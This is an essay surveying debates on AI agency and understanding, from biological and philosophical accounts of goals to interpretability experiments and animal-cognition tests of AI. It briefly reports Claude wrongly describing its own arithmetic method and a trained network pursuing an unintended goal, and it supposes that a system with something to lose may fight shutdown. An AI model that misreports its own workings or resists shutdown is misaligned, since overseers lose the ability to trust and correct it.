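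Jaeger thinks bigger models won't help, because AI is too "flat" to have the *hierarchical circularity* of living things. In a cell, enzymes build the membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and each depends on other parts that it helps to produce. A program can call itself repeatedly, but it doesn't build the computer that runs it. He would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" and drop "AI agent". His point about large and small worlds looks the weakest of the three now that people give language models vague requests in ordinary language and often get what they wanted.

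In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes four kinds of agent, which differ in how they control their behaviour. He uses lizards to represent the earliest *goal-directed* agents, which compare their situation with a goal and decide whether to act. Mammals such as squirrels are *intentional* agents, which imagine several possible actions and choose between them. Great apes are *rational* agents, which also understand causes and can reflect on their own decisions. Humans are *socially normative* agents, who form goals together and hold one another to them. Tomasello doesn't count a tiny roundworm as an agent, because it only reacts to what it meets. A machine could in principle satisfy his conditions for agency without maintaining itself.

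### A bacterium, a thermostat, a rat and a language model

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the sugar concentration around it with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the sugar. For Barandiaran and Almendros, the bacterium is a clear example of an agent. Its metabolism produces its parts and the membrane around them, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to keep producing them, and the cell itself changes how it moves. It also meets Jaeger's definition of an agent, but not Tomasello's, since it doesn't decide between courses of action.

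A thermostat also measures something, compares it with a standard and switches between two kinds of output. The two are very similar as control systems, so behaviour alone can't explain why one would be an agent and the other not. On the biological view, they differ because the bacterium dies if it does badly for long enough, while a thermostat is unharmed if it lets the house get cold.

A rat has the same stake in staying alive but controls its behaviour in a much more complicated way. When rats stop at a fork in a maze, they often look down one arm and then the other. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded brain cells during these pauses and found activity representing places ahead, first along one arm and then the other. The rats seemed to be trying out the routes in their heads before taking one.

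In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether a rat's actions depend on what it currently wants. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and later, away from the lever, made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those that had been made ill pressed less than the others. They had evidently been pressing to get the pellets, which they no longer wanted. Adams later found that very long training could remove the effect, as if the rats were now pressing out of habit.

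A language-model agent is a language model in a loop. A person gives it a task, the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new text. Barandiaran and Almendros think such an agent fails on individuality, because people build and maintain everything it depends on. It is also hard to tell which part would be the agent, since the parameters, the text and the hardware are separate. They think it fails on normativity as well, because the measure of error used to train it came from outside. It partly meets the third condition, since the loop allows it to redirect itself. They call it automatic, because it can carry out long operations unsupervised, but not autonomous, because it can't define its own identity or norms. Its behavior looks purposeful because it learned from text that people wrote with purposes in mind.

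As evidence, proponents of this view say that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but software agents now routinely find and fix errors in their own code. To defend their view, they have to say that the standard for judging the code wrong is still the user's.

### Accounts on which machines can qualify

Dennett, who proposed the Martian iguana, thought there was no further question about whose goals they really are. Under his *intentional stance*, we can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, so it will take an undefended queen. This is more practical than calculating what every transistor will do, which is hopeless, or reading the code, which is slow. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict in this way has goals in the only sense that matters. We could also say that a thermostat wants the room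 to be at 20 degrees, but that adds little to what we know from its design. He saw a difference of degree between a thermostat and a person, with no point at which real goals begin.

By this standard a language-model agent has goals, because assuming that "it wants the tests to pass" is a good way to predict what it will do. Critics usually object that the standard is too easy to meet. Dennett himself was interested in whether a system "really cares", which *Desire homuncularism* connects with having something at stake. A system that is indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool and should be easier to shut down than one with something to lose, which is more likely to fight for its goals.

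The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can produce a minimal kind of agency. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number as a reward and changes its behaviour to get more reward over time. Unlike an image classifier, whose answers don't affect which picture it is given next, the system changes the situation it faces by acting, so it has to learn which actions lead to good outcomes later. If it also uses a model of its environment to look ahead, Butlin thinks we can reasonably say that it acts for reasons.

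His argument gets support from neuroscience, because animals seem to learn in a similar way. Many of these systems learn from a quantity called the prediction error,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the future reward the system expected from the state it was in, *V*(*s′*) is what it expects from the new state, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a rat expects 2 units of food from a turn, gets 3 and expects no more afterwards, the error is 1, and it should value that turn more highly in future. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found dopamine cells in monkeys that behaved much like δ. The cells responded to unexpected juice, then to a signal that predicted the juice, and they fell quiet when the promised juice didn't come.

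The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes describing a system on five dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it acts for reasons. A language-model agent might be able to plan a software project, which a rat can't, and still be less autonomous than the rat. This approach fits the evidence about animals, whose abilities don't form a single scale either. But it describes the disagreement better than it resolves it, because Cochrane could accept the whole profile and still argue that one of the dimensions is essential to agency.

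*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) names an essential property of agency, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. A rat at a fork appears to have this ability and a thermostat doesn't. Whether language-model agents have it depends on whether LeCun is right that they can't predict the results of their actions.

The table compares how the main accounts would classify the four cases. Some entries apply an account to a case its author doesn't discuss.

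| Account | Bacterium | Thermostat | Rat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Agent | No | Agent | No, though it partly meets one condition |
| Jaeger | Agent | No | Agent | No |
| Tomasello | No | No | Intentional agent | Depends on whether it really compares possible actions |
| Dennett | Goals in a thin sense | Goals in a very thin sense | Goals | Goals |
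| Butlin | No sign of learning from reward | No | Agent | Plausible if it learned from reward on tasks with many steps |
| Dung | Low on most dimensions | Very low | Fairly high on several | High on planning, lower on autonomy |

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, accepts that machines can have goals. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), he argues that an agent must not only pursue goals but also have goals that fit together. A hungry rat that smells a cat has to settle on one course of action because it has only one body, whereas a language model can help one user write an advertisement while helping another get it banned. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), he adds that engineers would have to design or train AI agents for consistency, a requirement that earlier accounts of AI agency largely overlooked.

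The evidence doesn't yet settle whether language models have goals of their own, even on accounts that allow machines to have them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the models meet the main conditions for representing the world, but find it unclear whether they have the stable dispositions to act that wanting something requires.

### If evolution set the rat's goals

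If a model's goals aren't its own because they came from outside it, the same reasoning seems to apply to the goals of rats and humans. Natural selection gave rats the brain circuits that make sugar rewarding, because rats with those circuits left more offspring. Developers likewise adjust a model's parameters until it behaves as they want.

In 1987, Dennett told a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The person hibernates inside a robot, which has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries. Nobody can foresee what the robot will face, so it must be able to make its own plans. A critic might say that all its goals are really the sleeper's. But Richard Dawkins had described animals as survival machines that carry genes, and by the same reasoning our goals are really those of our genes. Dennett accepted the comparison and concluded that our purposes are derived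 in the same way as the robot's but are still just as real.

The simplest reply is that AI developers have intentions for their systems, whereas natural selection has none for the rat, so the rat's goals don't belong to anyone else. But this makes the ownership of goals depend entirely on history, which leads to odd results. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterial genome from synthesised DNA, closely copying a natural one, and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided. Suppose a later team designs a bacterium that seeks out spilled oil and feeds on it. People would have chosen what it swims towards, but it would grow or starve depending on whether it found oil, just as other bacteria depend on finding their food. It is hard to believe that food matters to the natural cell and not to the designed one. Shepherds have also bred dogs for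 centuries to want to herd sheep, and nobody doubts that the dogs really want to.

Another reply is that animals learn, but learning can't separate animals from AI. The philosopher Fred Dretske used learning to explain how a system can have reasons of its own. A thermostat turns on the heating because an engineer wired it to. A bird that has been sick after eating a monarch butterfly avoids monarchs because of its own experience, so the reason belongs to the bird. A neural network that learned by trial and error also behaves as it does because of its own history, while the bacterium, which inherited its attraction to sugar, would have no reasons of its own by this standard.

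The best reply is to consider what a goal does for the system that has it, wherever the goal came from. For example, Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't use. Natural selection gave it receptors that usually lead it to food, but a cell that finds only these chemicals will starve.

The other mistake was made by a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. They had trained it to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end. It had acquired a goal that nobody intended, but missing the coin was a failure only by the researchers' standards and left the network no worse off.

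Whether people set a goal doesn't determine whether it is the system's own. Shea argues something close to this in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He says that current systems act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they pursue goals their developers didn't want, but he doesn't think only biological systems can have purposes of their own. On this view, a machine trained by people could have its own goals, but today's systems don't because nothing they do is for their own sake.

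### What remains contested

AI systems do have something at stake in a sense, because training changes parameters that lead to low rewards and companies retire models that nobody uses. A defender of the biological view can reply that this resembles the selection of a breed, whereas a single bacterium could starve today. The reply is reasonable, but it reduces a difference in kind to a difference in what is at risk and how soon.

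Animals also pursue goals that are bad for them. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so intensively that they all die at the end of their first breeding season. Their urge to mate is surely their own, although it kills them. If the urge serves reproduction, it benefits the genes and not the animal, which is Dennett's point again.

Barandiaran and Almendros handle such cases differently, by allowing an agent's identity to consist of either a metabolism or habits that sustain one another. On this view, a philosopher who wants to write well is maintaining herself as a philosopher, even if she skips a meal to do it. This is a more convincing account of people, but it makes software harder to exclude from agency. They exclude language models partly because running a model doesn't change it, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and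 relies on notes. But an AI system that keeps notes and rereads them does change its later behaviour, though its parameters stay the same, and developers could let it keep learning from what it does. Nobody has said how much change of this kind would be enough for agency.

It is also unclear why an agent has to make its own parts. A robot could earn money, buy electricity and spare parts, and shut down permanently if it ran out of money. Its existence would then depend on its actions much as a bacterium's does. Jaeger would still not count the robot as an agent, because people manufacture its parts, but someone who cares mainly about what it has to lose could.

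Part of this argument is about how to use the word "agent", which no experiment can settle, but other parts are open to research. Matthew Egbert, a computer scientist who worked with Barandiaran on the bacterium example, has joined a three-year programme on whether artificial systems could have the kind of agency that living systems have, according to the University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026).

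Shea sees "tiny hints" that AI could develop in that direction, but thinks people can still choose to build more powerful tools that have no purposes of their own. Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, considers biological-style agency in digital systems a more plausible threat than superintelligence. He points out that bacteria and slime moulds had robust agency long before anything could think. If he is right, a machine much less capable than today's language models could come to have its own goals.

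## The case that current models do understand

A machine could lack goals of its own and still understand what it reads. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, thinks language models do understand. So does Adam Brown of Google DeepMind. Some philosophers go further and say the models already have general intelligence. For years, the only evidence on either side was what the models wrote. Researchers can now also change a network's internal state partway through a calculation and see whether the answer changes, which provides evidence that is much harder to dismiss.

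### Hinton on good autocomplete

Hinton accepts that chatbots are glorified autocomplete, as critics often call them, but thinks those critics haven't considered what really good autocomplete takes. "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said," he says in a passage that the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). For example, grammar and habit are enough to predict that a number follows "three coffees at £4 each and a cake for £5, so the bill came to", but predicting 17 reliably takes arithmetic. Training rewards the right number, so in Hinton's view it pushes the network towards learning arithmetic.

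Hinton's first example, as R&D World describes it, was a "little language model" that he built in 1985 to predict the last word of a three-word string. The strings were facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, such as "Colin has-father James". Each name passed through a handful of artificial neurons, too few for every person to have one. After training, some of these neurons represented a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although nobody had given the network this information. The network could also complete most of the few facts that Hinton had held back from training.

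Hinton thinks this small network joined two rival theories of meaning, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), which covers his January lecture in Hobart. Symbolic AI researchers held that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, while many psychologists held that it is a set of features. Hinton's network turns each word into a list of features and uses the features of the words so far to predict those of the next word. He believes large models work in broadly the same way, and he calls the idea that they store text and paste pieces of it together "nonsense".

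His argument shows at most that perfect prediction would require understanding. Real models make mistakes, and the argument doesn't establish how much understanding a given level of accuracy requires. GPT-4 decoded messages in a shift cipher much better when the hidden sentence was a likely one, which suggests that it partly applied the decoding rule and partly relied on familiar patterns of text. Gelman objects that he himself spends much of his time in research meetings doing glorified autocomplete. If people can say apt things this way, an apt sentence is weak evidence of understanding, whether it comes from a person or a model.

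Emily Bender, a linguist who helped coin the term "stochastic parrot" for language models, makes a more basic objection, which she defended against OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck in a 2025 debate (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). In her 2020 thought experiment with Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. One of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no useful advice because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. Today's chatbots give sensible answers to such questions. Bender can reply that the web is full of advice about bears, but then her objection no longer predicts what a model will fail to do.

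Hinton separated the philosophical question from the practical one when asked about Moravec's paradox in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He has since said that a model could in principle learn a great deal about the world from language alone, but would learn much more easily if it could also see and handle things.

### Two meanings of "general"

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He objected that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play worse than computers because they can't keep enough positions in memory.

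Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks LeCun confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he calls a system "general" if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says this is approximately true of human brains and the large networks behind chatbots. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

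LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but he also offered a calculation. Consider tasks that turn *n* on/off signals into a yes or a no. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of input, and each can have either answer, so there are

2^(2ⁿ)

possible tasks. Three signals give 256 of them. A million signals, about the number of fibres in one optic nerve, give 2 raised to a power that itself has more than 300,000 digits. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, could take at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different forms, so it can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of the tasks.

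The calculation is correct, but nearly all of these tasks are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. A brain could fail at every one of them and still learn anything with a useful pattern. Hassabis's definition has a different weakness. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable given enough time and memory, yet it understands nothing about cooking until someone gives it a suitable program. We can't use either definition to determine whether today's models know as much about a kitchen as a cat does, because that depends on what they have learned.

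### Brown's debate with LeCun

Brown and LeCun debated whether AI models understand at Pioneer Works, an arts and science centre in Brooklyn, which published the recording as *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. According to TeamDay's summary, *Do LLMs Understand?*, Brown said that the models understand genuinely but imperfectly, while LeCun called their understanding "superficial" because it has no grounding in physical reality. LeCun didn't deny that the models have some understanding, so the two disagree less than the slogans suggest.

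According to The Decoder's report on the debate, Brown's main evidence was that models can solve olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. He also sees no sign that more data and computing power have stopped helping. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This is further evidence against memorisation, but it does little to weaken LeCun's position, which already allows for success in mathematics.

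Brown also pointed to *circuits*, groups of connected parts inside a network that carry out a step in a calculation. Researchers have found circuits that do mathematics, though nobody programmed them. He compared AI systems to the fruit flies that biologists study, because a researcher can freeze a network, rewind it and examine it state by state.

### Philosophers who say general intelligence has arrived

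In February 2026, four professors at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, published a comment in *Nature* arguing that artificial general intelligence already exists. Erika Johnson, reporting for the university, connects their view with the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation.

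*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so current models may have it in one sense and not in another. Tests of cats and crows led to the same difficulty, because no species is best at everything. The four professors have a good case if "general" covers reading, arguing and programming, but a much weaker one if it also covers physical tasks such as clearing a table.

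The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in "Going Whole Hog" (2025) that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions as well as understanding. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question, they say, implies knowing something, and knowing implies believing. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words, since a low-level description doesn't rule out a higher-level one, in the same way that describing a brain as cells exchanging signals doesn't rule out its having beliefs.

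A critic can object that ChatGPT only produces text that looks like an answer. More conversations with ChatGPT won't settle this, but examining its internal calculations might.

### A board inside a network

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers train a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict some fact from the activations alone. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations until the probe's prediction changes, let the model finish, and check whether its output matches the new prediction.

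In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them. The model received only lists of moves such as "F4" from 20 million random games, without the rules or any mention of a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the team removed every game that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

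A probe could tell whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network. The team then chose one square and changed the activations *x* in small steps,

*x′* = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *L* measures how far the probe's report is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. If the probe had reported a white disc on E6, for example, they continued until it reported a black one, and then let the model predict the next move.

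The predictions matched the altered board. The model's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when checked against the altered board's legal moves, and the new ones averaged 0.12. In another test, on 1,000 boards that legal play can never produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have shown the model which moves were legal on these boards, so it must have been using something like a board to work them out.

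Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complicated probe, but in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and two colleagues showed that a much simpler one works if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

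### Steps on the way to an answer

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A single neuron in such a model usually has many unrelated roles, so the team trained a substitute model that was easier to interpret. It had 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The team traced how these features influenced each other, then tested their findings by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

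Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with those for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using both reasoning and memorised association.

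In another test, Claude completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. Changing them at that point, but not later, changed the ending. Claude had evidently chosen a rhyme and written towards it. The team found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

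The same research supports the claim that models use alien methods. When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Claude did calculate the sum, but when asked how, it wrongly described carrying the one, as schools teach.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They calculated how a tiny change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ would change the final layer, from which the model picks its words, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

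*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The team call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives.

They used the lens to swap concepts. If the activations score 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap changes the scores to 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant" and leaves everything else unchanged. The table gives some results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

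| Task | Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet | fight to light | "the coming fight" | "the morning light" |
| Capital of France | France to China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

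The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, so Claude must have worked it out on the way. In the last row, Claude kept writing in Spanish despite the swap, apparently because fluent continuation relies on other parts of the activations. When the team removed the ten strongest of these word patterns at each position, Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well on multiple-choice questions. With the heaviest version of this removal, however, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its working.

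The swaps often failed. On 50 two-step questions, they produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a wider set of 192 trials like the one with France, 76 succeeded, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked most often, and swaps between number words least often. A failure might mean that the model doesn't use the concept in that way, or that the lens found the wrong pattern for it.

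Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, as they should if the model works out the concept first. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the successes, that the patterns for France and Paris overlap, so swapping France also swaps the answer.

Nanda, who now leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available Chinese model. He reports this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic's paper persuaded him that models store intermediate results in this way, though he doubts that all the finer details hold for other models. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, as the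 overlap explanation predicts. His agreement on the main point matters because Anthropic was studying its own products and he works for a competitor.

### From a board to a kitchen

Othello-GPT refutes the claim that predicting a sequence can never produce a model of what the sequence describes. It leaves open how much of the physical world a network can learn from text. The list of moves in an Othello game exactly determines which of three states each of the 64 squares is in, but no written description of a kitchen determines the position of every slippery plate, half-open drawer and hidden object.

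An internal map can also be wrong in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal. When the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) discussed the *Nature* comment, a commenter who has reviewed this research noted that there is also negative evidence on world models. In 2024, for example, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan, and nearly all of its directions were valid. But the street map implied by those directions contained roads that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell to 67 per cent.

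Another worry is that a circuit found for one prompt may not operate on others. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their examples as "existence proofs" from a biased sample. The larger trials with the Jacobian lens partly address this worry, but they mostly concern facts that people often write down, such as how many legs an ant has.

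The concepts that Gurnee and colleagues found were also almost entirely words. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic contrasts this with human thought, which includes images, sounds and planned movements, and suspects the difference arises because writing words is the only action Claude can take. The method exaggerates the contrast, because the lens can find only concepts that match a single token and would miss a mental picture of a kitchen if there were one. A cat searching for a toy relies on its body and on a lasting memory of its own past. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the study, write in their commentary that Claude has neither.

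### Where the two sides agree

LeCun grants that language models are skilled at translation and programming and hold superhuman knowledge in text form. But he argues that their skill with language makes them seem smarter than they are, and in a lecture covered by The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026), he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Hinton agrees that seeing and handling things would make learning easier, and Google DeepMind builds world models and robot controllers alongside its chatbots.

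The experiments on couplets count against LeCun's most sweeping claim, that language models are completely incapable of predicting the results of their actions. Claude chose "morning" because it was planning to write "light" later, so it can look ahead when the action is writing a word. Nobody has yet run the same kind of experiment on a model that has to work out where a hidden toy went.

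## Do AI systems understand objects and space?

Researchers test AI systems on hidden objects, detours and shortcuts, mostly with experiments psychologists designed for animals and infants. Language models from 2024 did far worse than children on most of these tasks. Video models recognised impossible events almost perfectly in one test but did little better than chance in a harder one. Such scores are easy to misread, a problem animal psychologists have dealt with for more than a century.

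### Morgan's canon

In the 1890s the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan owned a fox terrier called Tony, who let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony liked to put his head through the railings and look at the road, and one day he happened to do so under the latch. He lifted it and the gate swung open. He needed nearly three weeks of further attempts before he went straight to the right place. A passer-by who saw him open the gate after that might have thought he understood latches.

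Morgan concluded from cases like this that researchers shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain its behaviour, a rule psychologists call *Morgan's canon*. Trial and error explains Tony's escape, so the escape isn't evidence that he understood the latch. The rule doesn't imply that dogs lack understanding. Morgan later added that if researchers have independent evidence of a higher ability in a species, they may use that ability to explain other behaviour.

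Image-recognition networks sometimes name objects in photographs more accurately than people do, yet changes too small for a person to notice can make them fail completely. The networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that they see objects as people do. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) compares them with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues.

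Morgan's canon is harder to apply to a computer than to a dog, because it isn't clear which of a computer's abilities count as lower. Working out an answer seems more impressive than recalling a stored one, but it can be the simpler explanation. A network that played legal Othello moves purely from memory would have to store more games than any computer could hold, whereas it could work out the legal moves with a small internal model of the board.

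### What a test allows a subject to show

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed test that the subject lacks the ability. Psychologists distinguish *competence* (what a subject can do) from *performance* (what it does in a particular test). Piaget found that babies don't search for a hidden toy until they are about eight months old. Renée Baillargeon later showed babies a screen that seemed to swing straight through a box hidden behind it. Babies of three and a half months looked longer at this than at a possible event. They apparently knew the box was still there, months before they could organise a search.

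Dogs do badly at invisible displacement tasks, where the reward travels in a container. According to Voudouris and colleagues, this is partly because the container distracts dogs and they follow it instead of the reward. Several other measures suggest that dogs know hidden objects continue to exist, though researchers still dispute whether dogs can infer a move they didn't see.

Arithmetic is a comparable example for language models. A model receives "100" or "99" as a single token, so in a sum like 100100100 + 999999, the chunks of digits it gets don't line up in columns. Models do much better at such sums when researchers reduce this problem, so judging them only by their original scores would have underrated them.

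Enthusiasts can use these two warnings as an excuse to blame every failure on the test, and sceptics can use them to dismiss every success as a trick. Researchers can avoid this by changing only the suspected cause and repeating the experiment, as Pfungst did when he stopped Hans from seeing the questioner. Without such a control, a high or low score usually can't settle an argument about ability.

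### The Animal-AI arena

Most tests of physical common sense in AI consist of questions. PIQA has more than 16,000, including whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a rubbish bag or a tin can. A model can answer this correctly using text about bags and cans, as it can with LeCun's falling pen. Animal experiments avoid this problem because the subject has to act.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated laboratory for such experiments. The subject controls a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. At each time step, the subject can move the ball forwards or backwards, turn it six degrees, do both at once, or leave it still. A physics engine simulates gravity, friction and collisions.

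Green and yellow balls stand for food. Red balls and red zones stand for something like an electric shock, and touching one ends the trial. The score starts at zero and falls by 1/*t* at each step, where *t* is the time limit in steps. This penalty takes the place of the hunger that keeps a laboratory animal moving. If the time limit is 250 steps and the subject reaches a ball worth 1 after 100 steps, its score is 1 − 100/250 = 0.6. The subject passes if its score is above a threshold that the experimenter chose.

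The main set of tests has ten levels, each with 30 tasks in three variants, which makes 900.

| Level | What the subject has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach a reward in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of several rewards |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get round or over walls, ramps and tunnels |
| 4. Avoidance | Collect rewards without touching harmful zones |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where a reward must be, or knock one off a ledge |
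| 6. Generalisation | Do tasks like those of levels 1 to 5 in new colours |
| 7. Internal modelling | Do tasks like those of levels 1 to 5 while the lights go on and off |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find a reward that has gone out of sight |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the side with more or larger rewards |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use an object as a tool to get a reward |

Many tasks are close copies of animal experiments. In one, the green ball starts in the middle of a red zone, then rolls behind a wall while the lights are out. Another is a version of string-pulling, in which only a U-shaped block can drag the ball out of the red zone.

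### The 2019 competition

The organisers first used these tasks in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that drew more than 60 entries. Developers knew the arena and its objects but didn't see the tasks until they had finished training their agents. The two best entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, had learned by trial and error over 70 million and 20 million time steps respectively. Children aged 6 to 10 did significantly better than both agents over the whole set of tasks, although the agents beat them at food retrieval and roughly matched them on preferences.

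Voudouris and colleagues later ran their own agents and calculated where each would have ranked in a field of 64. Dreamer, the world model that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, would have come 25th, a weak result given that they had trained it on one variant of every task in the set. An agent that followed a few handwritten rules would have come 27th. It headed for any reward its sensors detected and, when stuck, moved forwards and to one side until it was free. An agent that moved at random would have come 60th, one place ahead of a standard learning program.

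The rule-following agent did well at "internal modelling" although it has no internal model, which is a good reason to apply Morgan's canon to the names of the levels. It used simulated rays that detect what they hit, so darkness may not have hindered it as it hinders an agent with a camera. Passing that level is therefore not enough to show that an agent remembers the layout of the room. Object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning were difficult for every agent and for the children.

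### Three language models and 59 children

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same arena. They gave each model 40 tasks, four from every level, and ran every task three times. An earlier study had given the same tasks to 59 children aged 6 to 10.

The models steered the ball by writing short scripts with three commands. *Go* moves the ball a number of steps, *Turn* rotates it by a number of degrees, and *Think* lets the model write out its reasoning without affecting the arena. For example, a model could use *Think* to write that the reward was probably behind it, then use *Turn* to rotate 180 degrees. After each script, the model received its remaining health and one picture of the new view, then wrote the next script. The instructions explained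 every kind of object and how to approach it.

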